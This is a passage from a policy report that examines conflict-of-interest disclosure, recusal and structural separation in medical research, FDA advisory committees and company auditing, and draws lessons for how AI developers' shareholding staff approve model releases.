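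The setting may have exaggerated the effect. The doctors knew they were in a study, and reading three summaries in a row made the change of funder easy to notice. The company version also mentioned the lead author's financial ties, as NEJM Clinician points out, so the doctors may have been reacting to those. Two other randomised studies found little or no effect: *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, with general practitioners, and *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, with Dutch psychiatrists.

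The Dutch study also found that psychiatrists who took money from the company or met its sales representatives found the trial more credible. Readers of an AI risk report may have similar ties to the developer. Investors in the developer and businesses that have built products on its model have their own reasons to accept a reassuring conclusion.

### How much to discount a sponsored result

Doctors may be acting reasonably when they put less trust in a company's trial, because some problems can't be detected by reading the paper. The Incidental Economist lists withheld data, unpublished negative trials and ghostwritten papers. But it is hard to know how much less to trust the trial.

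The best estimate comes from Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review that pooled earlier comparisons of company-sponsored and other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If both groups had tested equally good products, sponsorship would account for about a fifth of the favourable sponsored results (27 of every 127, since the same number of independent studies would have produced 100). But companies may choose to test products that are more likely to succeed, and a reader would not know which favourable results were due to sponsorship.

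The usual quality checks did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of these checks and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment). A sponsor can still influence a study through the questions it asks, how it analyses the data and the "spin" it puts on the conclusions. Cochrane found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies. Lisa Bero, a co-author of the review, told the University of Sydney (2017) that researchers had "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases".

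Researchers' personal financial ties may matter too, and they resemble an AI executive's shareholding more closely than sponsorship does. The 2026 review of doctors' conflicts cites a study by Ahn and colleagues in which the odds of a positive trial result were 3.6 times as high when the lead researcher had a financial tie to the drug's maker. That doesn't prove the money caused the results, since companies may seek out researchers who already believe in a drug.

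### Publishing drug companies' payments to doctors

Disclosure could also work by changing what conflicted people do, even if readers ignore it. The best field evidence comes from laws that make drug companies publish their payments to doctors.

Massachusetts introduced such a law in 2009. Chao and Larkin, in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, compared prescriptions by 5,730 doctors in Massachusetts and four other states over 48 months. Massachusetts doctors cut their prescriptions of brand-name drugs relative to doctors in the other states. The change began before the state had released any data, so it could not have been caused by patients or hospitals reacting to the figures. Some doctors may have changed their behaviour to avoid looking biased, as optimists about disclosure would expect.

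*Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) compared doctors on either side of the state's borders and also found a fall in all three types of drug studied. But prescriptions of cheap generic drugs fell too. Manchanda told Medical Xpress (*Doctors write fewer prescriptions after sunshine laws reveal drug company payments*, 2017) that doctors who were watching themselves might now be prescribing too little. An AI executive anxious to look impartial could likewise hold back a safe model.

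These results are hard to credit to disclosure alone, because the Massachusetts law also banned gifts and at first restricted meals. UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts* reports that in an earlier version of Chao and Larkin's study, doctors who took the largest payments showed no significant change.

Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2025), in *From symbolism to substance*, argue that disclosure laws work only when they are detailed, public and enforced. They credit the Massachusetts law with a 44% cut in companies' spending on doctors' travel, and found no significant effect from weaker laws in Maine, Minnesota and West Virginia. They inferred the 44% indirectly, by comparing Massachusetts with Maryland, which had no disclosure law until a federal one took effect in 2013. Travel payments in Maryland then fell 44% relative to those in Massachusetts, and they concluded that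 the Massachusetts law had already achieved a similar cut. Their estimates for Maine and Minnesota were about as large but much less certain, so those laws may have worked too.

A more recent study better tests disclosure without a gift ban. In 2021 the federal law began to cover nurse practitioners, physician assistants and similar staff. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* (Nadeem, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed 1.25 million prescribers and compared these staff with doctors, whose payments were already public. The generic share of the newly covered group's prescriptions rose by 0.23 percentage points more than the doctors' share did, or about one prescription in 430. Nadeem and colleagues consider this too small to matter clinically. The group had limited room to improve, since about 85% of its prescriptions were already generic, and those who received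 payments got only about $500 a year on average. The pandemic may also have affected the comparison.

Restrictions seem to do more than disclosure, at least in combination. *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management*, a 2026 review, describes a study of opioid prescribing at American teaching hospitals. Disclosure rules were associated with a 2.5% fall in the amount prescribed. The fall was 8.8% at hospitals that also limited gifts, outside fees and visits from sales representatives.

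Drug companies still pay American health providers, and in 2025 they paid them $14.7 billion (Catherman, *Pharma companies paid providers $14.7 billion in 2025*). Catherman also describes how a company can get around the reporting rules by funding a nonprofit, which can then pay doctors without reporting it. An AI company's disclosure rule could have the same weakness if it covered a signer's shares but not their interests in suppliers or investment funds.

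### Reading an AI developer's safety report

AI developers often release a model with a system card, which describes the model's abilities, test results and safeguards. Suppose a system card stated that everyone who wrote and approved it owned shares in the company. A reader could infer that any bias probably favoured release, and could look more closely at ambiguous results and at conclusions that went beyond the data.

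The disclosure statement would not show how far to discount the conclusions. Medicine has a rough figure because researchers could compare many sponsored studies with independent ones. AI has no similar figure because few outsiders have tested frontier models with anything like the developer's access.

Other parts of the journals' rules might be more useful to copy. A system card could state who chose the tests, who analysed the results, who could change the wording, and whether outside testers had seen all the data. Under the latest guideline for reporting trials, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, authors should describe any steps they took to stop a conflict from affecting the work. For an AI company, that might mean naming an independent reviewer and publishing the reviewer's objections.

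Readers would also need to see the evidence. Disclosing that the respondents to Anthropic's staff survey owned shares might have made a reader suspicious, but METR had to examine the questions and the follow-ups to find the survey's flaws.

Publishing the test plan in advance would also help, because readers could see whether the developer dropped a test or moved a threshold after seeing the results. Medicine has made more progress on plans than on data. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that, of 409 heavily cited company-sponsored trials, the full plan was available for 359, but the data were available to other researchers for only five. AI developers have an additional reason to withhold data, because some test results could help people misuse a model. They could still give the full results to a reviewer who agreed to keep the dangerous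 details secret.

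## Research ethics boards and drug committees: disclosure with recusal

Medical journals ask reviewers and editors with a conflict of interest to step aside, but mostly rely on them to do it. US federal rules require recusal when a member has a conflict, both on the ethics boards that approve research on people and on the panels that advise the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new drugs.

### What an ethics board decides

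An institutional review board (IRB) must approve most American medical studies on people before they begin. Its members decide whether the researchers have kept the risks as low as they reasonably can, whether the likely benefits justify those risks, and whether the consent form explains them properly. The board can demand changes, reject a study, or suspend one that has started. Like the people who sign off on an AI model, its members judge risks that fall mainly on others.

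For federally funded research, 45 CFR 46.107 bars a board member with a conflicting interest from taking part in the first or any later review of a project, except to provide information that the board requests (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). The rule for trials that the FDA regulates, 21 CFR 56.107, has the same wording (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations). Both rules also require at least one member who is not affiliated with the institution and has no immediate family member who is.

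The exception for information is sensible because a cardiologist who helped design a heart trial may know better than anyone why the team chose a particular dose. The board can question her and then decide without her.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was an 18-year-old with a mild form of a rare inherited disease that stops the liver from clearing ammonia from the blood. He controlled it with drugs and diet. In September 1999 he joined a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, which aimed to find a safe dose and was not expected to cure him. Doctors infused him with the trial's highest dose of a virus carrying a working copy of the faulty gene. His immune system reacted violently, his organs failed, and he died four days after the infusion.

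James Wilson, who directed the university's gene-therapy institute, had founded Genovo, a company that paid about a fifth of the institute's budget in return for rights to the institute's discoveries. Wilson controlled up to 30% of Genovo's stock, and the university owned about 5%. When another company bought Genovo in 2000, Wilson's stake was reportedly worth $13.5 million and the university's $1.4 million.

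A university committee reviewed these interests in 1995, and the university allowed the arrangement with restrictions. Under his recusal, Wilson did not recruit or treat the participants, and other doctors led the clinical work. But he still ran the institute, had helped to develop the treatment, and was the trial's official sponsor in dealings with the FDA.

The consent form also disclosed that Wilson, the university and Genovo had a financial interest in a successful outcome, but it did not give the size of anyone's stake.

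FDA inspectors later found that Gelsinger's blood ammonia had been above the trial's limit shortly before the infusion, and that earlier participants had suffered liver reactions that should have led the team to stop and consult the agency. They also found that the consent form left out the deaths of monkeys that had received a similar treatment. The university disputed some of the findings, and the researchers pointed out that the monkeys had received much higher doses. In 2005 the university paid about $517,000, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle Justice Department claims, including that it had misled regulators and the ethics board about the trial's safety. Wilson accepted limits on his role in human trials until 2010.

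Nobody has proved that Gelsinger died because of the money. The medical cause was his immune reaction to the infusion, which he probably would not have received if the team had applied the ammonia limit or stopped after the earlier reactions. The shares may not explain those failures, because researchers without any shares also want to finish their trials, and success would have brought this team prestige as well as money. The team made one important decision, to test the treatment on fairly healthy adults, partly because a bioethicist at the university had argued that the parents of dying babies could not freely consent. The shares gave Wilson and the university a reason to press on, but the public evidence does not show whether they would have acted differently without them.

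The missing safety information probably mattered more to a volunteer than the missing share values. A volunteer could have judged the danger directly from the liver reactions and the monkeys, but could only have guessed at it from Wilson's 30% stake in Genovo.

The FDA halted the institute's human trials in January 2000, and the university later ended its clinical work altogether. That April the American Society of Gene Therapy adopted a policy stricter than disclosure, under which researchers who select patients, obtain their consent or manage their care should not own shares in the company sponsoring the trial. The government acted more slowly, issuing non-binding guidance on financial interests in human research in 2004. In 2011 it lowered the value at which federally funded researchers must report most outside interests to their institutions from $10,000 to $5,000.

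### Board members with industry ties

The Gelsinger case concerned the interests of researchers and their university, but members of ethics boards often have ties to industry too. In a study published in 2006, Campbell and colleagues surveyed 893 IRB members at 100 academic institutions and found that 36% had at least one relationship with industry in the previous year. Members had disclosed only two thirds of these relationships to their boards, and nearly a third of those who reported a conflict took part in reviews anyway, according to a summary in *Institutional review board challenges related to community-based participatory research on human exposure*.

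An industry tie is not always a conflict. A member who advises a maker of heart drugs can fairly review a psychology experiment, so the 36% figure overstates the problem. But the members were reporting their own conduct, and some may not have wanted to admit breaking the rule.

Campbell and colleagues repeated the survey in 2014 and received 493 responses, The Rheumatologist reported when the results came out in 2015. About a third of members still had industry ties. The share who thought a colleague had failed to disclose a financial relationship properly had fallen from 10.8% to 6.7%, and more institutions seemed to have a written definition of a conflict. Disclosure had improved, but many physicians were still voting on studies in which they had an interest instead of recusing themselves.

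The rule has a weakness: it usually relies on members to disclose their own conflicts. If self-interest works as automatically as Moore and Loewenstein argue, some members will sincerely believe they have nothing to declare. An AI company has an advantage here because it already knows which employees own its shares.

### When the whole institution gains

A university can have an interest in a study even if no one on its ethics board does. Sponsored trials bring in money and prestige, and sometimes the university owns part of the company. If every board member at Pennsylvania with Genovo shares had recused themselves, the remaining members would still have worked for a university that owned shares in the company.

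*Members of the Same Club*, based on interviews with people who work on IRBs, reports that some boards want more research from drug companies and believe that quicker reviews will attract it. One interviewee thought fast reviews benefited everyone as long as their quality did not suffer, but others were warier. Researchers may also go "IRB shopping", choosing the board they expect to be easiest or fastest. Some institutions have set up separate research organisations with their own boards, which gives researchers another place to apply.

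Commercial boards have a more direct stake because the clients whose studies they review also pay them. Company auditing has the same problem. A board that often rejects studies could lose clients to a more lenient one. Recusing individual members would not help, because every member's salary depends on the same fees.

In *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?*, Lemmens and Elliott argue that commercial boards have a fundamental conflict of interest. They note that the share of clinical trials in academic settings fell from 63% in 1994 to 26% in 2004 as work moved to companies. The opposing essay argues that no data connect a board's profit status with the independence or quality of its reviews, and that regulators' actions and accreditation suggest commercial boards do at least as well as many academic ones.

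The reply gives good reason not to assume that a nonprofit board is independent, since universities also want the business. But the lack of data is only slightly reassuring, because a lenient board could keep a clean record for years if few of the studies it approved were dangerous.

An internal AI safety committee has an institutional conflict of interest. Even if none of its members owned shares, they would still work for a company that earns money only if it can release its models.

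### How the FDA screens its advisers

The FDA has more than 30 advisory committees of outside experts. They often vote on whether to approve a new drug, but the FDA makes the final decision. Conflicts of interest used to be very common. Public Citizen, a consumer group, cites a newspaper investigation which found that at 92% of drug committee meetings between January 1998 and June 2000, at least one voting member had a conflict.

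Before each meeting, members fill in a confidential form listing their relevant financial interests, including those of a spouse or dependent child. FDA staff then decide whether a member has a conflict. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, describes what can happen next:

- The member stays away from the meeting, either by choice or because the FDA insists.
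- The FDA grants a waiver because the financial interest is too small to matter much, or because it needs the member's expertise enough to outweigh the conflict.
- If the problem is only an appearance of bias, such as a close relationship with someone at the company, the FDA can authorise the member to take part.

When the FDA grants a waiver to a committee member with a financial interest, it must publish the type and size of the interest and its reasons for granting the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting. This combines disclosure with a judgment by someone other than the conflicted person.

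GAO counted the results for the committees that review opioids and for the 17 other committees at the FDA's drug centre:

| Committees | Period | Invitations to members | Recusals | Financial waivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid committees | June 2018 to May 2025 | 496 | 15 | 1 |
| Other drug committees | June 2018 to September 2024 | 2,566 | 123 | 51 |
| Cancer drugs committee (included in the row above) | June 2018 to September 2024 | 673 | 57 | 24 |

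The FDA lost about 3% of invited members to recusal at the opioid meetings and 8% at the cancer meetings. The agency can manage these losses because it can look for replacements at universities and hospitals across the country. The number of excluded experts may be higher if staff avoid inviting people with obvious conflicts.

The single opioid-committee waiver went to a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. The FDA concluded that the member's expertise was necessary and that the stake was too small to be likely to affect their judgment. It noted that the two holdings made up less than 5% of the member's investments, not counting property.

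The screening has some large gaps. FDA officials told GAO that they rely on what members disclose and do not check other sources, which they consider unreliable or not directly relevant. The FDA also keeps its appearance authorisations confidential because it believes government ethics rules generally prohibit releasing them. It granted 123 between fiscal years 2018 and 2024.

Another gap concerns the committee members who represent patients or consumers, many of whom help run advocacy groups. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, found that at 38% of 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one of these representatives was active in a group that took drug company money that year. At 11% of the meetings, the money came from the company whose product the committee was reviewing. The FDA form covers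 such ties under the heading "Other Involvements", in a section that takes up about 2% of the form. A representative could easily overlook that section, or might not think of a donation to a charity as a personal interest.

### Current FDA policy

Drug committee members with a financial conflict still may not take part unless the FDA grants a waiver. A 2007 law capped the number of waivers, and a 2012 law removed the cap. Between 2015 and 2024, waivers went to at most about 4% of meeting participants in any year.

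The public has a harder time finding out how the agency applies the rule. The FDA used to publish a ten-step procedure for deciding whether a member had a conflict and whether to let them take part. It withdrew this guidance in 2019 to update it. The FDA still had not replaced it when GAO reported in March 2026, more than 13 years after Congress required new guidance. The health department agreed with GAO's recommendations to set a timetable and to publish the FDA's current methods in the meantime.

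In April 2025 the FDA announced that employees of the companies it regulates would no longer serve as official committee members, except where the law requires it. Industry representatives did not vote, and the conflict rules did not apply to them, so the change may affect discussions more than outcomes. In September 2026 the FDA (2026) began a nationwide search for new scientific members and consumer representatives.

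A dispute that summer showed how much a committee's advice depends on who chooses its members. The FDA was reconsidering restrictions on several peptides, which clinics and online sellers promote for healing injuries and building muscle despite little evidence that they work. Earlier versions of the responsible committee, made up mostly of university experts, had voted against a series of peptides. The new committee included more than half a dozen people who ran clinics, online businesses or pharmacies specialising in them, according to ABC News' *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (2026). RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest. In July the committee narrowly voted in favour of six peptides (ABC News, *FDA advisers narrowly vote to add 6 peptides*, 2026), though the vote does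 not bind the agency.

The members might have voted the same way even if their businesses had no money at stake, because officials who wanted looser rules could have chosen people who already believed in peptides. Either way, recusal offers little protection if the people who appoint a committee want a particular answer and can choose members likely to give it.

### Do financial ties affect votes?

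Pham-Kanter (2014) compared the votes of 1,379 FDA drug committee members with their reported financial interests. The data covered 15,739 votes at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. The Incidental Economist's *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) converts some of the results into probabilities:

| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the company, relative to members with no ties | Chance of voting for the company |
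|---|---|---|
| All members | – | 52% |
| Only to the company under review | 1.49 times (p = 0.03) | 63% |
| To that company and its competitors | 1.16 times (p = 0.48) | Not significantly higher |
| Served on an advisory board only for that company | 4.97 times (p = 0.005) | 84% |

Members with ties to several companies may have been less biased because approval of one company's drug could hurt another company that paid them. They may also have been leading experts whom every company wanted to hire, and who could therefore risk annoying any one company.

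The study counted only ties that members had reported, so reporting a tie was not enough to make these members vote like their colleagues. The study does not show that the ties caused the votes, since companies may have sought out doctors who already liked their drugs. The conflicted members were also not necessarily wrong, since some of the drugs deserved approval.

Other research is less clear. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. Members' expertise and other characteristics were more strongly related to their votes than conflicts were. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a review of 18 studies,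 found mixed evidence on members' votes. It found a much more consistent pattern among members of the public who spoke at meetings, where those with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. The FDA encourages these speakers to disclose their interests but doesn't screen them for conflicts.

The mixed results may partly reflect the FDA's screening. If the agency had already excluded the members with the largest conflicts, researchers would be comparing unconflicted members with members whose conflicts it considered tolerable.

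### Recusal in a company full of shareholders

Recusal at an AI company would involve much larger financial stakes and far fewer possible replacements. The FDA granted its opioid-committee waiver partly because the member's stock was worth no more than $50,000 and made up under 5% of their investments. The average Anthropic employee's $44 million holding is at least 880 times as large, and many employees' holdings are probably most of what they own. These holdings also tie employees to only one company, the kind of tie that Pham-Kanter linked to favourable votes.

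A simple calculation shows why the number of conflicted people matters so much. Suppose a committee has 11 voting members, the number of core members on each of the FDA's opioid committees, and they vote independently. If each has a 52% chance of voting yes, a majority will do so about 55% of the time. If a financial tie raises one member's chance to 63%, the figure becomes 58%, and if ties raise all 11 members' chances to 63%, it becomes 82%. Recusing the only conflicted member would remove nearly all the extra bias, but recusing one of 11 would achieve almost nothing if another shareholder took the seat. The calculation assumes that the ties caused the difference in Pham-Kanter's study, and AI executives may be more or less biased than doctors, but the same logic would apply with other numbers.

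A company could grant waivers, as the FDA does when it can't do without someone's expertise. But if nearly every qualified signer needed a waiver, the company would be relying on disclosure alone. Publishing the size of each signer's stake and the reason for accepting it would still improve on what OpenAI and Anthropic do now.

Another response is to define a conflict more narrowly. The National Cancer Institute faced a similar shortage on its ethics board for children's cancer research, where some members were also investigators in the research group whose work they reviewed. OHRP, the federal office that oversees such boards, was willing to accept the institute's criteria for deciding when those members had a conflict, subject to some changes. An AI company could likewise recuse only the people who had built or tested the model. This would reduce the risk that staff approve a model because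 they are proud of it or want to protect their earlier judgments, but not the risk that they approve it because they own shares in the company.

A strict recusal rule might leave the company with no authorised signer. At Anthropic, both signers would probably have to step aside and leave the decision to people outside management, such as the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Bringing in outsiders can also take scarce experts away from other work. OpenAI gained an independent overseer when Christiano joined its safety committee, but the US government lost some of his help because he recused himself from model evaluations at its AI testing centre.

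Ethics boards let members with a conflict of interest provide information, which suggests how outsiders could decide without losing the staff's knowledge. Employees who own shares would present the evidence and answer questions, but leave the decision to the outsiders. The outsiders would still depend on these employees to tell them what had gone wrong in testing. In the Gelsinger case, the government alleged that the ethics board had received misleading information about the trial's safety. A board that is misled could approve a dangerous study even if none of its members had anything to gain.

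## Company auditors: from disclosed fees to banned services

A public company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside accounting firm checks them every year. Investors rely on the auditor's opinion, but the company pays for it. Under this client-pays model, an auditor who is too strict can lose the client, as a commercial ethics board can. The United States first dealt with auditors' conflicts of interest mainly through disclosure, then moved to structural separation after a major accounting scandal.

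### The compromise of 2000

By the late 1990s the largest accounting firms earned much of their income from consulting, often for companies they also audited. Arthur Levitt chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. He feared that auditors would be lenient with a company to protect their consulting work for it, and in 2000 he proposed banning much of that work. Three of the five largest firms, including Arthur Andersen, lobbied hard against the plan and won support in Congress. Kenneth Lay, the chairman of the energy company Enron, wrote to Levitt to oppose it.

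Levitt settled for a weaker rule that barred auditors from some services, such as keeping a client's books. They could still design a client's financial computer systems under certain conditions, and do up to 40% of a large client's internal audit work. The SEC relied on disclosure for the services that remained legal, requiring most public companies to publish what they paid their auditor each year for the audit and for other work. The rule took effect in February 2001, but the SEC delayed the limits on valuation and internal audit work until August 2002.

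There was already evidence that auditors did not reliably report their own conflicts. In January 2000 the SEC released a review that had found 8,064 breaches of the independence rules at PricewaterhouseCoopers, many of them investments in companies the firm audited. Nearly half of the firm's partners had reported at least one breach. Random checks then showed that many partners had failed to report some of their breaches, even though they knew the SEC was watching.

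### Enron and Arthur Andersen

In March 2001, Enron disclosed that it had paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for the previous year's audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen's chief executive later told Congress that much of the $27 million was for tax and audit-related work, so the figure overstates the firm's fees for consulting in the usual sense. But investors could see that Enron was an exceptionally valuable client, and few seem to have been alarmed.

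That November, Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million over four years, largely by keeping losses and debts in partnerships outside its accounts. It filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001.

Andersen's partners had known that the account was risky. In February 2001 a group of them discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to do so. A memo of the meeting recorded that fees could reach $100 million a year. The following month, after Enron complained, Andersen took Carl Bass off Enron matters. Bass belonged to the internal group that advised the firm's auditors on difficult accounting questions, and he had objected to some of Enron's methods. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a similar role, and would face similar pressure if executives could reassign a member who objected.

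The $52 million total was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm had little reason to risk its reputation for Enron. But Enron mattered far more to the Houston office and to the partner who ran the account. Investors could not tell from the disclosed fees how much that partner's career depended on keeping the client happy.

Enron's collapse doesn't prove that consulting corrupted the audit. The audit fee alone was one of the largest in the country, and Andersen might have compromised the audit to keep that fee even without the consulting work. Andersen staff shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then the firm had lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

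### What Sarbanes-Oxley separated

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The SEC carried out much of it in *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*, a rule that took effect in May 2003. The main changes dealt with different sources of pressure on the auditor:

| Source of pressure | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Auditors want consulting work, or have to check work their own firm did | A ban on most consulting for audit clients, including systems design, valuation and internal audit |
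| The lead partner grows close to the client | The lead and reviewing partners must leave the audit after five years, and stay away for another five |
| Auditors hope for a job with the client | A one-year wait before a member of the audit team can take a senior financial post there |
| Managers choose and pay the auditor | An audit committee of independent directors hires the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work |

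The SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* (2003) emphasized the audit committee. Committee members may not take consulting fees from the company or belong to its management, but they may own its shares, and companies often pay directors partly in stock. Congress was mainly worried about managers deceiving shareholders, so it made sense to let shareholders' representatives choose the auditor. That reasoning does not extend to an AI safety committee, which also has to protect people who own no shares.

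Sarbanes-Oxley also replaced the system in which large accounting firms reviewed one another with inspections by a new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Under the old system, Andersen announced a month after Enron's bankruptcy that it had passed its latest review, by Deloitte. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members, and public companies and brokers fund it through compulsory fees, so a company cannot cut its payment if it dislikes what the inspectors find.

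The chief executive and finance chief still sign the accounts, however many shares they own. Sarbanes-Oxley increased their responsibility by making them personally certify the accounts, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. Auditing therefore keeps the conflicted executive in the decision but requires a second signature from someone with fewer reasons to please that executive.

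### The rules in late 2026

Rule 2-01 is the SEC's main rule on auditor independence. According to the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, auditors must be independent of their clients "both in fact and in appearance". An auditor fails the rule's general test if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the auditor could not be impartial. In applying this test, the SEC considers whether the auditor shares an interest with the client, checks its own work, acts as the client's manager or employee, or argues the client's case.

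More specific rules cover common situations. The firm, the audit team and the people who supervise the team may not own any of the client's shares, and neither may their spouses or dependants. The ban also applies to every other partner in the lead partner's office, even one who has never worked on the audit. Firms may not lend to their clients or go into business with them. An audit partner's pay may not depend on selling other services to the audit client. The audit committee must approve in advance any service that is still legal, such as most tax advice.

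The PCAOB's *Section 3. Auditing and Related Professional Practice Standards* also bans contingent fees, which depend on a particular result, so an auditor could not accept a bonus for approving the accounts by a certain date. A launch bonus for someone who signs off on an AI model creates much the same incentive.

In 2020 the SEC relaxed some details of its auditor independence rules. For example, an auditor can now keep a student loan from a bank they audit if they took it out before they had any connection with the audit. The stated purpose of the changes, in the SEC's *Qualifications of Accountants*, was to focus on relationships more likely to threaten an auditor's objectivity. TXCPA's *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022) accepts that a few of the old rules were outdated, but objects that the SEC ignored extensive evidence of firms failing to comply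 with the existing rules.

Auditor independence rules may change further. At a conference in May 2026, the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, argued that the PCAOB should revise or drop independence standards it had adopted temporarily more than twenty years earlier. "They don't need their own rules," he said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026). The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* schedules a proposal for board consideration in the first quarter of 2027. The SEC might also revisit Rule 2-01, but the Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026) gives 2027 as the earliest date for a proposal.

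Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, denies that he wants to weaken the auditor independence rules. *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (Ho, 2026) describes his concern that private equity firms are buying into accounting firms, which creates conflicts the old rules did not anticipate. Hohl also repeated a complaint from one company's directors that the independence rules left them with no choice of auditor. Only a few firms can audit a large multinational, and a firm that already advises the company may be ineligible.

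### Disclosure to a committee that can act

Companies still publish their auditors' fees, and the reforms added disclosure to the audit committee. Under PCAOB Rule 3526, the auditor must tell the committee about its relationships with the company.

*Communication with Audit Committees About Independence* explains that before taking on a new client, an audit firm must describe in writing any relationship with the company or its senior financial staff that might reasonably seem to affect its independence. The firm then discusses the possible effects with the company's audit committee. It must repeat this at least once a year, under the part of the rule quoted in Mondaq's *PCAOB Staff Provides Guidance on Audit Committee Communications*. The firm must also confirm in writing that it is independent.

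Suppose a partner's daughter takes a job in the client's finance department. If she is senior enough to influence the accounts, Rule 2-01 would bar the partner from the audit. If her job is junior, the firm might still have to tell the committee, which could decide whether to ask for a different partner.

Unlike the listeners in the coin-jar experiment, committee members can refuse to buy a service, question the auditor or hire another firm, and the auditor knows this when deciding whether to accept a conflict. The disclosure they receive is also routine and in writing, which should make it less awkward to act on.

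The committee's choice is harder when the auditor has already broken a rule. Replacing the auditor mid-year is expensive and may delay the accounts, so both have a reason to decide that the breach did no harm. The PCAOB issued guidance on such cases in 2019, after its inspectors found deficiencies in what firms were telling committees. The guidance, which *Audit Committees* (2019) quotes in part, requires the auditor to summarise every violation from the past year. WilmerHale's *PCAOB Offers Guidance on Communications to Audit Committees Related to Independence* (2019) notes that the firm and the committee must each decide that the audit can continue. This is better than leaving the decision to the auditor alone, although neither is neutral.

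### Did consulting fees make audits worse?

The fee disclosures gave researchers the data to test Levitt's fear, and the first two major studies reached different answers.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, examined about 3,000 companies that disclosed their fees in early 2001. They looked at how far each company's profit depended on discretionary accruals, which are accounting estimates that managers can adjust, such as how many customers will fail to pay. Companies that paid their auditors relatively more for services other than auditing had larger discretionary accruals. These companies were also more likely to meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts, which can be a sign of manipulation. Their share prices fell slightly when the fees became public, so investors took some notice of the disclosure.

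In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) measured auditors' willingness to displease a client more directly. They studied more than 1,100 companies in financial distress. An auditor who doubts that such a company will survive the next year is supposed to include a warning in the audit report, which managers dread because it can scare off lenders. Auditors with high consulting fees were about as likely to issue a warning as those with low fees. DeFond and colleagues suggest that auditors' fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed their wish to keep the fees.

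Later studies mostly weakened the case against consulting. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, found that the link between consulting fees and accruals depended on how researchers measured accruals, and largely disappeared once they controlled for companies' financial performance. Larcker and Richardson (2004), in *Fees Paid to Audit Firms, Accrual Choices, and Corporate Governance*, found this link in only about 8.5% of companies, which tended to have weak boards.

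In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) studied companies that had to correct their published accounts, a clearer sign that an audit had failed. They used confidential fee data from the accounting firms for the years before the disclosure rule. They found no significant link between corrections and fees for systems design or internal audit, two services that Congress had banned. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditor learned more about the business. Fees for a miscellaneous group of other services were associated with more corrections.

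Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014) argued in *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality* that researchers had been looking at the wrong fees. An auditor might be lenient to win new consulting work, and the money would appear in a later year's accounts. They found signs of this in the years before Sarbanes-Oxley. If they are right, investors could not have learned of the problem in time from the fee disclosures.

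None of these studies randomly assigned fees. A fast-growing company that is buying its rivals needs more consulting and has accounts that are harder to audit, so higher consulting fees could be linked to worse audits even if every auditor were honest. On balance, the studies offer only weak evidence that consulting fees made the typical audit worse.

This doesn't show that auditors were unbiased. The studies compared auditors who earned a lot from consulting with auditors who earned little, but clients were paying all of them for audits. If audit fees were enough to bias everyone, this comparison would not reveal it.

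### Inspections and the client-pays problem

The evidence for inspections is better. PCAOB inspectors examine audits at foreign accounting firms whose clients sell shares in the United States, but for years some countries refused to let them in. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors in these countries with auditors elsewhere. Those who might face an inspection were more likely to warn that a client could fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways, but the firms compared were under similar American rules.

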